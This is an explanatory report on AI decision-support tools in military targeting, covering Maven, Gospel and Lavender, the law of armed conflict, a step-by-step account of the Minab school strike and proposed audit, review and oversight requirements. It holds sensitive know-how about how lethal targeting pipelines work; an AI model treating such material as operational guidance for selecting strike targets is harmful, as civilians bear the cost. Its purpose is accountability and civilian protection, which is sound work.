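# AI decision-support tools in lethal systems: how to design and judge their uncertainty handling, access controls, audit trails and refusals

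## How AI tools take part in decisions to strike

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon. Armed forces use such tools for supply, maintenance and planning whole campaigns. The tools discussed here help soldiers find, describe and rank people and places that an aircraft or artillery battery may then attack. A person with the authority to order the strike, the approver, formally decides. By the time a case reaches the approver, other people and software have already determined which sites to consider, what each one probably is and how much civilian harm to expect. AI tools are used mainly in the work of intelligence staff, who do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting according to an estimate cited in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024).

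### From finding a target to assessing the strike

The targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain, is the series of steps a military follows to find a possible target, check and approve it, strike it, and assess the result. The cycle may take weeks for a planned target and minutes for one that appears during an operation. Armed forces use different names for the steps, and staff go back a step when new intelligence arrives, but the order is broadly the same everywhere.

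Drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. By 2019, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video, as Nadibaidze and colleagues note. Image-detection models therefore search the images first. Engineers train a model on pictures in which people have marked vehicles, launchers or ships by hand. The model then draws boxes around similar shapes in new pictures, labels each box and usually adds a confidence score, which is a number or word for how likely the output is to be right. The model relies on appearance, and a view from above often doesn't show whether a long flat roof covers an arms store or a classroom, so someone has to bring in other evidence.

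Data fusion combines evidence such as intercepted calls, location tags, infrared readings and older intelligence reports into a target record, the database entry that states what a site or person is, what evidence supports this, and when someone last checked it. Fusion helps most when the sources are independent. If an old record lists a compound as a barracks and two other feeds have copied that record, the screen may show three sources in agreement when there is only one. When the target is a person, fusion can also involve prediction. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly ran machine learning over phone metadata from Pakistan and scored each person on how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of a militant courier. They add that such scores were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

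Analysts next vet the candidate against the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as schools and hospitals that no one may attack. They also write a target file with the site's location, its function and the evidence. Language models, the kind of AI that produces text, now help with the writing. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* reports that people familiar with the Pentagon's practice told the BBC that such models helped to identify possible targets and to prepare one-page reports for superiors. The superior then learns of a doubt in the underlying record only if the one-page report includes it.

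There are usually more candidate targets than aircraft to strike them, so a person or a program has to rank them. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an invented but realistic example in which software combines intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians. It then produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate (a forecast of the harm to nearby civilians and civilian buildings). Whoever sets the weights used in the ranking decides what counts as important. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model can also learn in training to rank targets that are easy to confirm above those that matter more.

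The next step is to match a weapon to the target. In the same example, the target is about to move, and the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The only available bomb has a larger blast radius, so the software recalculates the expected civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. This example shows the tool working as its designers would want. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that the American system in use in Iran recommends weapons based on stock levels and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

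Then the approver decides, a crew carries out the order, and analysts compare new images with earlier ones to judge what the weapon did. Detection software can help with this. The assessment also affects later strikes, because tools that recommend weapons by past performance depend on it. If a bomb flattens the wrong building and someone records "target destroyed", the error enters the data as a success.

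### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, in the definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues take from the International Committee of the Red Cross, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. A decision-support tool shows its output on a screen, and nothing happens until a person acts. The difference matters in practice because the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support tools, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out.

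The distinction between a decision-support tool and an autonomous weapon is clear on paper, but in practice it depends on what the person does between the recommendation and the order. For example, an officer might have to clear forty recommendations before noon, without access to the images behind them or a second source to check them against. The officer could reject any of them but would have no basis for doing so. If automatic approval would have produced the same strikes, the human step has become a formality, and the system works much like an autonomous weapon with a delay. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe this as the worry that people turn into "rubber stamps". An Israeli intelligence officer, speaking anonymously about the Lavender system in Gaza, recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and contributing nothing except a stamp of approval.

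A low rejection rate does not prove that this has happened, because careful vetting earlier in the cycle also leaves little to reject. The review should be judged by whether reviewers reject the wrong entries that reach them.

The form of a tool's output also affects how easily it can be checked. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish tools that describe, by organising and presenting data, from tools that predict and tools that prescribe a course of action, and they note that one system may do all three at once. An operator, the person who works with the tool and reviews its recommendations, can check a description of a vehicle against the photograph. A recommendation to hit a certain building tonight with a certain bomb combines an identification, a forecast and a choice, which the operator must separate before checking any of them.

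### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to run computer vision over drone video. Google took part but let its contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018. The government owns the current product, the Maven Smart System, and the software company Palantir develops it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The system gathers drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps on one screen, where yellow boxes have marked potential targets and blue boxes no-strike zones. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's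 everything app*). A flaw in a system shared this widely can affect many users at once.

Palantir later added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven when the United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. By October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over which uses the company would permit. A spokesperson confirmed the halt to MeriTalk in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, had replaced Anthropic's. The component that ranks and drafts can therefore change while the system's name and interface stay the same, and a buyer can't rely on earlier test results once it does.

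Named officials vouch for the outline of this account. Schuyler Moore, then technology chief of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the command had used Maven to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people had double-checked its recommendations. Her statement is good evidence that Maven was used, but weaker evidence of how thorough the checking was. The language models' contribution is less certain. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and an order of priority. The BBC's account of target identification and one-page reports relies on unnamed sources.

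Israel's Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings, equipment and other objects as targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, has spoken publicly about the directorate that uses it and about its output, so the evidence for its existence and purpose does not depend on anonymous testimony. Its data sources remain secret. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America described one weakness in its after-action report on the 2021 fighting in Gaza. The system lacked data on what was not a target, because the military had discarded the material that analysts examined and rejected. Without such examples, a model has little from which to learn how an ordinary warehouse differs from a weapons store.

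Almost everything public about Lavender, a database of people, comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose testimony +972 Magazine and Local Call published and shared with The Guardian. The officers said it used AI to link tens of thousands of Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, with a cut-off score for inclusion. The Israeli military disputes this, saying that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. Both sides therefore accept that the database exists and that analysts consult it, but they disagree about how much of the judgement the software made and how much checking took place. An outsider would need the system's own records to learn much more, since the directives are evidence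 only of what analysts ought to do and the testimony is limited to what six officers saw.

### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan and order an attack, whatever software they use. Under the rule of distinction, they may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A school can lose its protection if an armed force uses it for military purposes, and it regains that protection when the use ends, so the date on a target record matters as much as the label.

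Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if commanders expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A collateral damage estimate covers the expected civilian harm, but no software measures military advantage in the same units, so weighing the two remains a judgement.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, to give effective warning where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. What is feasible depends partly on equipment. If a tool lets an analyst pull up a recent image of the target in seconds, checking that image arguably becomes feasible where it was not before, and a commander who skips the check has less of an excuse.

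### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst might approve a mislabelled building as a target, or never look at the clinic next door because the system did not mark it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the bias to be worst when a system merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the pace is fast.

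Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault. It means rejecting a machine's correct advice, and it can also lead to deaths. For example, an officer who has seen too many false alarms might dismiss the software's correct warning that families have moved back into a building. Correcting one fault can worsen the other. A caution printed on every output may teach people to doubt all the software's advice, when the aim is for them to accept good advice and catch bad advice.

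### What better information can do for civilians

Supporters expect, with some reason, that these tools will reduce harm to civilians. Some wrongful strikes happen because nobody knew that a record was out of date or that people had returned to a house. Software that monitors more feeds can detect such problems, show protected sites on the same map as the targets and recalculate the likely harm for each weapon. It also frees staff time; according to Clubic, Sankar claims that one person can now plan in hours what used to take fifty people two weeks.

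Commanders can spend the saved hours on checking targets or on striking more of them. Somalia gives a rough indication. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) relays figures from The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. They attribute 64 strikes to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after, with at least 25 civilian deaths before and at least 79 after. That is about 0.4 deaths per strike before and 0.5 after. The United States also loosened its targeting rules and moved approval down the chain of command in those years, so the rise does not show that Maven caused harm, though it also does not support the claim that Maven reduced harm.

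A tool's effect on civilians therefore depends on its particular features and how people use them. Three questions help judge each feature. Does it make a wrongful strike easier, for example by hiding the age of the evidence or presenting a weak match as a recommendation? Does it reduce the time for checking, either directly or by sending more cases to the same number of reviewers? Does it make responsibility harder to trace, so that nobody can later establish who knew what or which version of the software produced the advice?

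A machine-written one-page report may give a hurried approver a clearer view of the case than a thick file would. But if the report leaves out the date of the last check, an error is easier to miss. Unless the system keeps the draft, its sources and the analyst's changes, investigators will struggle to find out whether the tool or the analyst left the date out.

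## The Minab school strike, traced step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and an American target record still described the school as an IRGC facility.

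Many people handled the wrong entry over roughly ten years, so someone might have caught it at many points. At any of these points, a design feature could have changed the outcome only if it showed the right fact to someone with the time and authority to act on it. A warning is not enough if it reaches only an analyst who cannot correct the record or a commander who has already decided to go ahead.

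Most of the public information about the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously to two news organisations. Bloomberg's account, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, draws on people directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. CNN published its account on 7 July and repeated the main finding nine days later in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events, and commercial satellite images support the earliest part.

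### How the school kept a military label

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News's summary of CNN's findings. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from the naval installation.

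An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main database staff use to develop targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Someone would therefore have had to find the analyst's note and copy the correction into the MIDB. Nobody did this, although staff reviewed the building several times.

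It is less clear what those reviewers looked at. The Free Press Journal relays a New York Times finding that targeting staff used images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, when the fence and the playground were already there. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's report that data on the IRGC site was more than ten years old, which fits an undivided compound better. Newer images would have solved the problem if the ones used were too old to show the playground, but would not have helped on their own if the playground was visible and nobody recognised it.

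### From the database to the first day's targets

Analysts updated records before the war but could not get through them all. Aydogan reports that they refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes sense for hitting missile launchers, which can move, but less for protecting civilians, because the people inside a fixed building can change. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people playing in the school's yard, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek account of CNN's report. One new check in the last weeks before the war might have been enough to show that civilians were using the site.

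The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, placed the IRGC's naval division high on its list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old label, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but the Los Angeles Times reports that staff using Maven did much of the work in several minutes. Investigators later reviewed databases, images, communications and computer logs, and found that the people involved had been highly confident the site belonged to the IRGC.

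The error came from a record that people maintained, and the published accounts do not allege that an AI model misread a picture of the school. A list drawn up by hand could have included the same record, which is the best argument in the software's defense. But when a long list takes a few minutes instead of several hours of staff work, reviewers have almost no time to open a file and look at an image. How much the lost time mattered depends on whether slower reviewers would have looked at anything new. Earlier reviews of this building, presumably made under less pressure, had left the label in place. On 12 March, more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its investigation continued.

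### Two accounts of a missed warning

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

CNN's sources said the targeting databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was years old and needed rechecking. According to LiFO, the warnings were built into a system in which a senior officer had to approve each addition to the strike list. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the school strike.

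The accounts, one of people waiting for a warning and the other of people overriding one, are compatible if they concern different people using different software. Senior officers could have overridden warnings in the databases and the approval system, while staff working in Maven assumed that it would flag any problem. This would be especially likely if the warnings were not carried into Maven with the records, but no official has publicly confirmed whether they were. Each failure may also have made the other more likely. An officer who believes that later software will catch a stale record has less reason to stop for a warning, and a colleague who sees no warning in Maven may assume that the record is sound, which is an error of omission.

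The two accounts point to different remedies. Bloomberg's suggests adding an alert for old data to Maven. CNN's suggests that such an alert already existed elsewhere and failed to stop the strike, so a second one might fail in the same way. By CNN's account, much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so the warnings may have appeared on many records. A commander could not have used a general warning about age to tell which of those records was for a building that was now a school. A warning that the building had gained a fence, a separate entrance and a playground since its last review would have been much harder to dismiss. The analyst's 2019 note came close to this, but it was in the wrong system.

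### Who is responsible for the data

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that users often come to understand such a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

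Palantir has an obvious interest in this answer, but the known facts about the data support its first part. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* carries CNN's March report that Centcom created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The claim about fault is harder to assess, because software can work exactly as its contract specifies and still contribute to an error if its users believe it runs a check that it doesn't. A contract clause may settle who is liable for a mistake, but an operator preparing a strike list is unlikely to have read it. A buyer should therefore require the screen to show which checks the software has run on a record and which ones a person still has to do.

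After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the intelligence behind a target for facts that would rule it out, or for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One anonymous source familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many records the software checked, how many problems it missed or how many false alarms it raised. The addition suggests that such a check was technically feasible before the war, and that leaving it out was a choice about what to build and buy. The check would not necessarily have found the analyst's note, because software can only review the intelligence it has access to. It may also strengthen the expectation that misled Centcom's staff, unless they know what it covers.

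### The civilian-harm review that did not happen

The Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth cut the teams from about 200 people to fewer than 20, although senior officers had advised him to keep the programme (Defense One, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026). Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. By August, according to Defense One, the Pentagon might partly restore the programme.

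No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials involved in the investigation blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. More staff would not have helped if planners still had not sent them the target. The review had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory.

The officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the site. It might have, because these specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, and anyone mapping the area around the naval base would have had to consider a building less than 100 yards away, whatever its label. But even the full team of ten would have had about 100 targets each to cover on the first day. Hiring delays and a lack of guidance from senior leaders had also slowed the programme, according to a May 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which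 the Democratic lawmakers Crow and Warren cite in a letter to Hegseth. The report found that the department had mostly completed 7 of the programme's 11 objectives.

An automatic comparison with the no-strike list needs far fewer people, but it works only if the school is on the list. *Clarification* (Madhani, Frankel and colleagues, 2026), a correction to an Associated Press story, refers to a Pentagon office that was discussing how to update out-of-date no-strike lists. If the list had the same gap as the target record, the comparison would have found no match and falsely reassured the planners.

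### The death toll and the unreleased report

The first missile hit shortly after 11:15 a.m. An injured teacher recalled that the second came less than a minute later, according to the monitoring group Airwars (2026). The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children. Bloomberg's sources counted two missiles, but a legal analysis in Just Security describes a third strike.

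Death tolls differ by source:

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, updated 8 October 2026 | At least 157, all identified by name | 123 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156, including a six-month-old fetus | 120 students |
| Drop Site News, October 2026 | At least 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | 168 |

Drop Site's figures come from WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Some of the disagreement seems to come from the number 168, which the prosecutor described as an earlier count of all the dead but state media gave as the number of children. Airwars has the strongest method because its researchers compiled names and ages from dozens of sources. Its total differs from the prosecutor's by no more than one.

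By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported American investigators' preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. An officer from outside Centcom then led a full investigation and submitted a report in April, which Centcom has held since. Cohen's sources said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. They also said that by early July nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace that stage.

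American leaders' public statements have been harder to reconcile with the preliminary finding. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in July that it might never be possible to say what had happened. In May, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, described the school as an active cruise-missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. It concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, a duty under the law of armed conflict, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

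As of early December 2026, the Pentagon was not known to have released its own report. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried Bloomberg's news that senior officials meant to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included language to force its release. The report could change parts of this sequence, above all by showing whether anyone working in Maven could see the warnings.

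### Where a design feature could have helped

The table lists the failures in order. The features in the second column are possible remedies, but nobody has shown that any of them would have saved the school.

| Failure | Feature that might have interrupted it | What the feature needed in order to work | What software could not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the main database | A link that attaches every note about a place to its target record | Matching coordinates or site numbers in both systems, and a named person who must resolve each note | Too few analysts to deal with the notes |
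| Several reviews left the label unchanged | A side-by-side view of old and new images that highlights new walls, entrances and playgrounds | Recent images, and reviewers with the right to correct the record | The decision to refresh mobile sites first |
| The old record entered Maven and became a recommended target | An age limit that keeps an unchecked record off the recommended list | A date for the last real check, stored separately from the date of the last edit | The demand for more than 1,000 targets in a day |
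| Commanders passed over the warnings | A block that a second officer can lift only with a written reason | Warnings specific enough to be worth reading, and a second officer who does not answer for the number of targets | Commanders who are willing to accept the risk |
| Staff expected Maven to find stale data | A panel that lists which checks the software has and has not run | An accurate list that changes with every software update | Staff who have had no training on the tool's limits |
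| Staff prepared the list in minutes | A limit on how many targets one reviewer can clear in an hour | A command that leaves the limit switched on | Political pressure for speed |
| No civilian-harm specialist saw the site | A required sign-off before a site joins the strike list | Qualified people to sign, and a current register of schools | The cut from ten staff to one, and the decision to leave them out |

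The link for the 2019 note looks like the best of these remedies. It would have given someone almost seven years to correct the record, most of them without a war to prepare for, and it would have supplied the specific fact the later warnings lacked. The remedies further down the table had to work within days or hours and depended on people under orders to move fast.

An age limit would have needed a plan for the records it held back. As an invented example, suppose that 400 of 1,000 targets were out of date and that an analyst needed half an hour to compare each one with a recent image. The work would take 200 hours, or ten hours for each of 20 analysts, so the delay need not be impossibly long. Analysts could shorten it further by starting with the records where a mistake would kill the most civilians, such as fixed buildings in towns. Before the war, they worked in nearly the opposite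 order.

Their commanders decide whether they get those ten hours. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when a country has chosen to start the operation. The planners of the February strikes were preparing to attack first, so their commanders could have allowed more time or approved a shorter target list.

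## What law and policy require of these tools

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, gives the fullest statement of the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the rule probably binds them anyway as customary law, the unwritten law formed by states' consistent practice, according to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025). Article 57 does not mention software, so a designer has to infer what the screen must show from what the commander must establish.

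### What "everything feasible" means for a tool

Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could put a civilian on the target list. Someone decides which kinds of people or objects an armed force may lawfully attack, chooses a method for recognising them, and picks the features it will look for. The tool and its operator then sort individual cases, and they may have to identify and locate the target again before the strike. Taking care at one stage doesn't remove the duty at the others. NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners had mistaken it for a different building, not because anyone had judged the embassy to be a lawful target.

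The choice of features matters because many tools rely on proxies. Carrying munitions for an armed group may make a person a lawful target. Lavender reportedly used features such as changing phones often or belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. These facts do not make a person a lawful target; they only raise the probability that the person is a fighter. A tool should therefore show evidence that bears on the legal ground for attack separately from evidence that only correlates with it.

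"Feasible" means practicable, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. In Wolf's reading, a state may weigh the civilians a precaution would spare against the time, staff and missed targets it would involve. It can't do that without knowing how often the tool is wrong, so he treats measuring the error rate as the first precaution. Suppose a slower method would halve the errors. With a tool that gets 200 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong, it would remove 100 errors, but with one that gets 10 wrong, it would remove only five. The law could therefore require the delay for the first tool but not the second.

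A contract has to define the error rate precisely, because similar names are used for the share of civilians who are flagged and the share of flagged people who are civilians. The commander needs the second figure. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are fighters, and a tool flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 900 fighters and 990 civilians. The supplier can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, although more than half of the people on the list are civilians.

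The tool recommends only outputs that score above a threshold, and setting that threshold is a legal decision as well as a technical one. Wolf imagines a profile where 99 per cent of the people who match it fully are real targets, but only half of all real targets match it fully. Accepting partial matches finds more targets but also puts more civilians on the list. The commander has to justify that trade-off, so the supplier shouldn't set the threshold without the commander's knowledge.

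Human review counts as a precaution to the extent that it catches errors. Wolf expects that few reviewers will have time to reconstruct how a complex tool reached its result. They are more likely to check whether the result looks right, which still requires access to some of the underlying data. The only check that officers reported for Lavender was whether the person was male, which could catch only one kind of mistake.

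Three requirements for a tool's output follow from the duty. The output must name its sources because, in the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), relying on a single tool's output to decide that an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law. The ICRC gave this view in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it had commissioned, and asked for designs that let users challenge an output and check it against another source. Copies of one old record should count as a single source.

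The output must also show the age of its evidence, counted from the last time someone checked how the site was used.

Finally, the output must state any doubt about the target. Under Article 52 of the same protocol, if there is doubt whether a school, a house or a place of worship is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. If a tool shortens "probably a barracks, last image six years old" to "barracks", its output hides the doubt that should trigger this presumption.

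### Does a weapons review cover software?

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A new missile clearly needs this review, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) found that it is unsettled whether decision-support tools do. The paper reports the ICRC's position that a tool built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare, and that a tool that influences how armed forces use weapons is part of a "method".

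A rule requiring review of anything that influences how forces use weapons could cover almost everything in a headquarters, including maps and spreadsheets. A workable test might be whether the software can change who or what is on a target list. A buyer doesn't have to wait for lawyers to agree on a test, since a state may review a tool even if Article 36 does not require it to.

A tool could pass the review and still cause problems in use. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, accept that Lavender and Gospel could in principle meet the formal criteria. They locate the problem in how soldiers use such systems, above all in how many targets the systems generate and how quickly. A review also covers only one version of a tool for one purpose. Assaad and Dorsey point out that machine-learning models may change after deployment, and that operators turned Maven from video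 analysis to targeting. They argue that such a shift calls for a new review. Replacing Maven's language models in 2026 arguably called for one too.

In practice, legal review requires a written statement of the use that the lawyers assessed, an identifier for each version of the tool, and a list of the changes that reopen the review. Without the list, the people who install an update will decide for themselves whether it needs a new review.

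### What the main policies demand

Treaty law leaves most of the detail to national policy. The documents in this table set the most detailed requirements for the tools and their users.

| Document | Human judgement | Traceability | Testing | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Methods and data sources that staff can audit | Realistic tests before fielding | Yes, on the department, for weapon systems |
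| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936, November 2024 | Named senior officers answer for responsible use of AI | Documentation across the system's life | Testing and assurance across the system's life | Yes, on the ministry; on suppliers through their contracts |
| Political Declaration on military AI, November 2023 version | Training that helps users avoid automation bias | Methods, data sources and documents that defence staff can audit | Tests for clearly defined uses | No |
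| US Senate committee's draft defence act, June 2026 | Operators can supervise, intervene and stop the system | Records of target-selection data and logic | Tests against adaptive adversaries | No, unless Congress enacts it |

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that cue or rank possible targets for an operator. It does not cover software that sends the same ranked list to an analyst, with no weapon attached. Connecting that software to a fire-control system, as some experimental programmes mentioned by Blanchard and Bruun have done, could therefore bring it under the directive without any change to the model. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate" human judgement has lacked a clear definition. A specification therefore has to define it by stating what the reviewer must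 see, and for how long, before approving anything.

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth called for the department to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and for its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". His instructions bind the department but cannot override the law of armed conflict or an act of Congress. Thirty days is little time for a full legal and technical review of each new model. A buyer who wants to meet the deadline and still check each model properly needs a fixed set of test cases that staff can rerun in a few days.

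The UK's JSP 936 is broader than the American directive because it governs the Ministry of Defence's use of AI in general, including targeting aids that have no weapon. The Political Declaration also covers decision support, but it is an unenforceable statement of good practice that states may endorse.

The United Nations group that meets in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons has a mandate limited to systems that act without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun cite measures in the November 2024 version of the group's "rolling text" that would also suit decision support, such as responsible chains of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents. The text is a non-binding draft that changes as states comment. The group was due to report to a review conference in 2026, so a buyer should check what that conference adopted before borrowing the 2024 wording.

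The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same image-analysis model to an army and to a civilian rescue agency may have to meet the act's requirements for the civilian version. The act gives the army no right to any documentation required for that version, but the army can ask for the same documentation in its contract.

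### The American bills

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 is in force. According to LawAI, a research institute, the act's main AI provisions include a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing models the Pentagon already uses. The framework could become a useful source of test requirements, though a general assessment of a model won't show how it performs on old target records.

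The bills for 2027 would go further. The House Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, closing the directive's largest gap for the tools discussed here. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the extension would be a "big change".

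The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would assign the testing to an office that faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill's monitoring duty applies to "autonomous weapons systems" (U.S. Senate, 2026), so some of the duties might not apply to a tool that only makes recommendations.

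How far the other bills reach depends on small differences in wording. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. Senator Adam Schiff's, in the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), uses "identify, select, or engage". Because of the "or", a system that finds targets but leaves the firing to a person could qualify, if it counts as a weapon system at all. Senator Mark Kelly's bill avoids that problem because its requirement for human judgement, in the U.S. Congress text, covers any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation, so it appears not to cover a tool whose recommendations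 a person approves.

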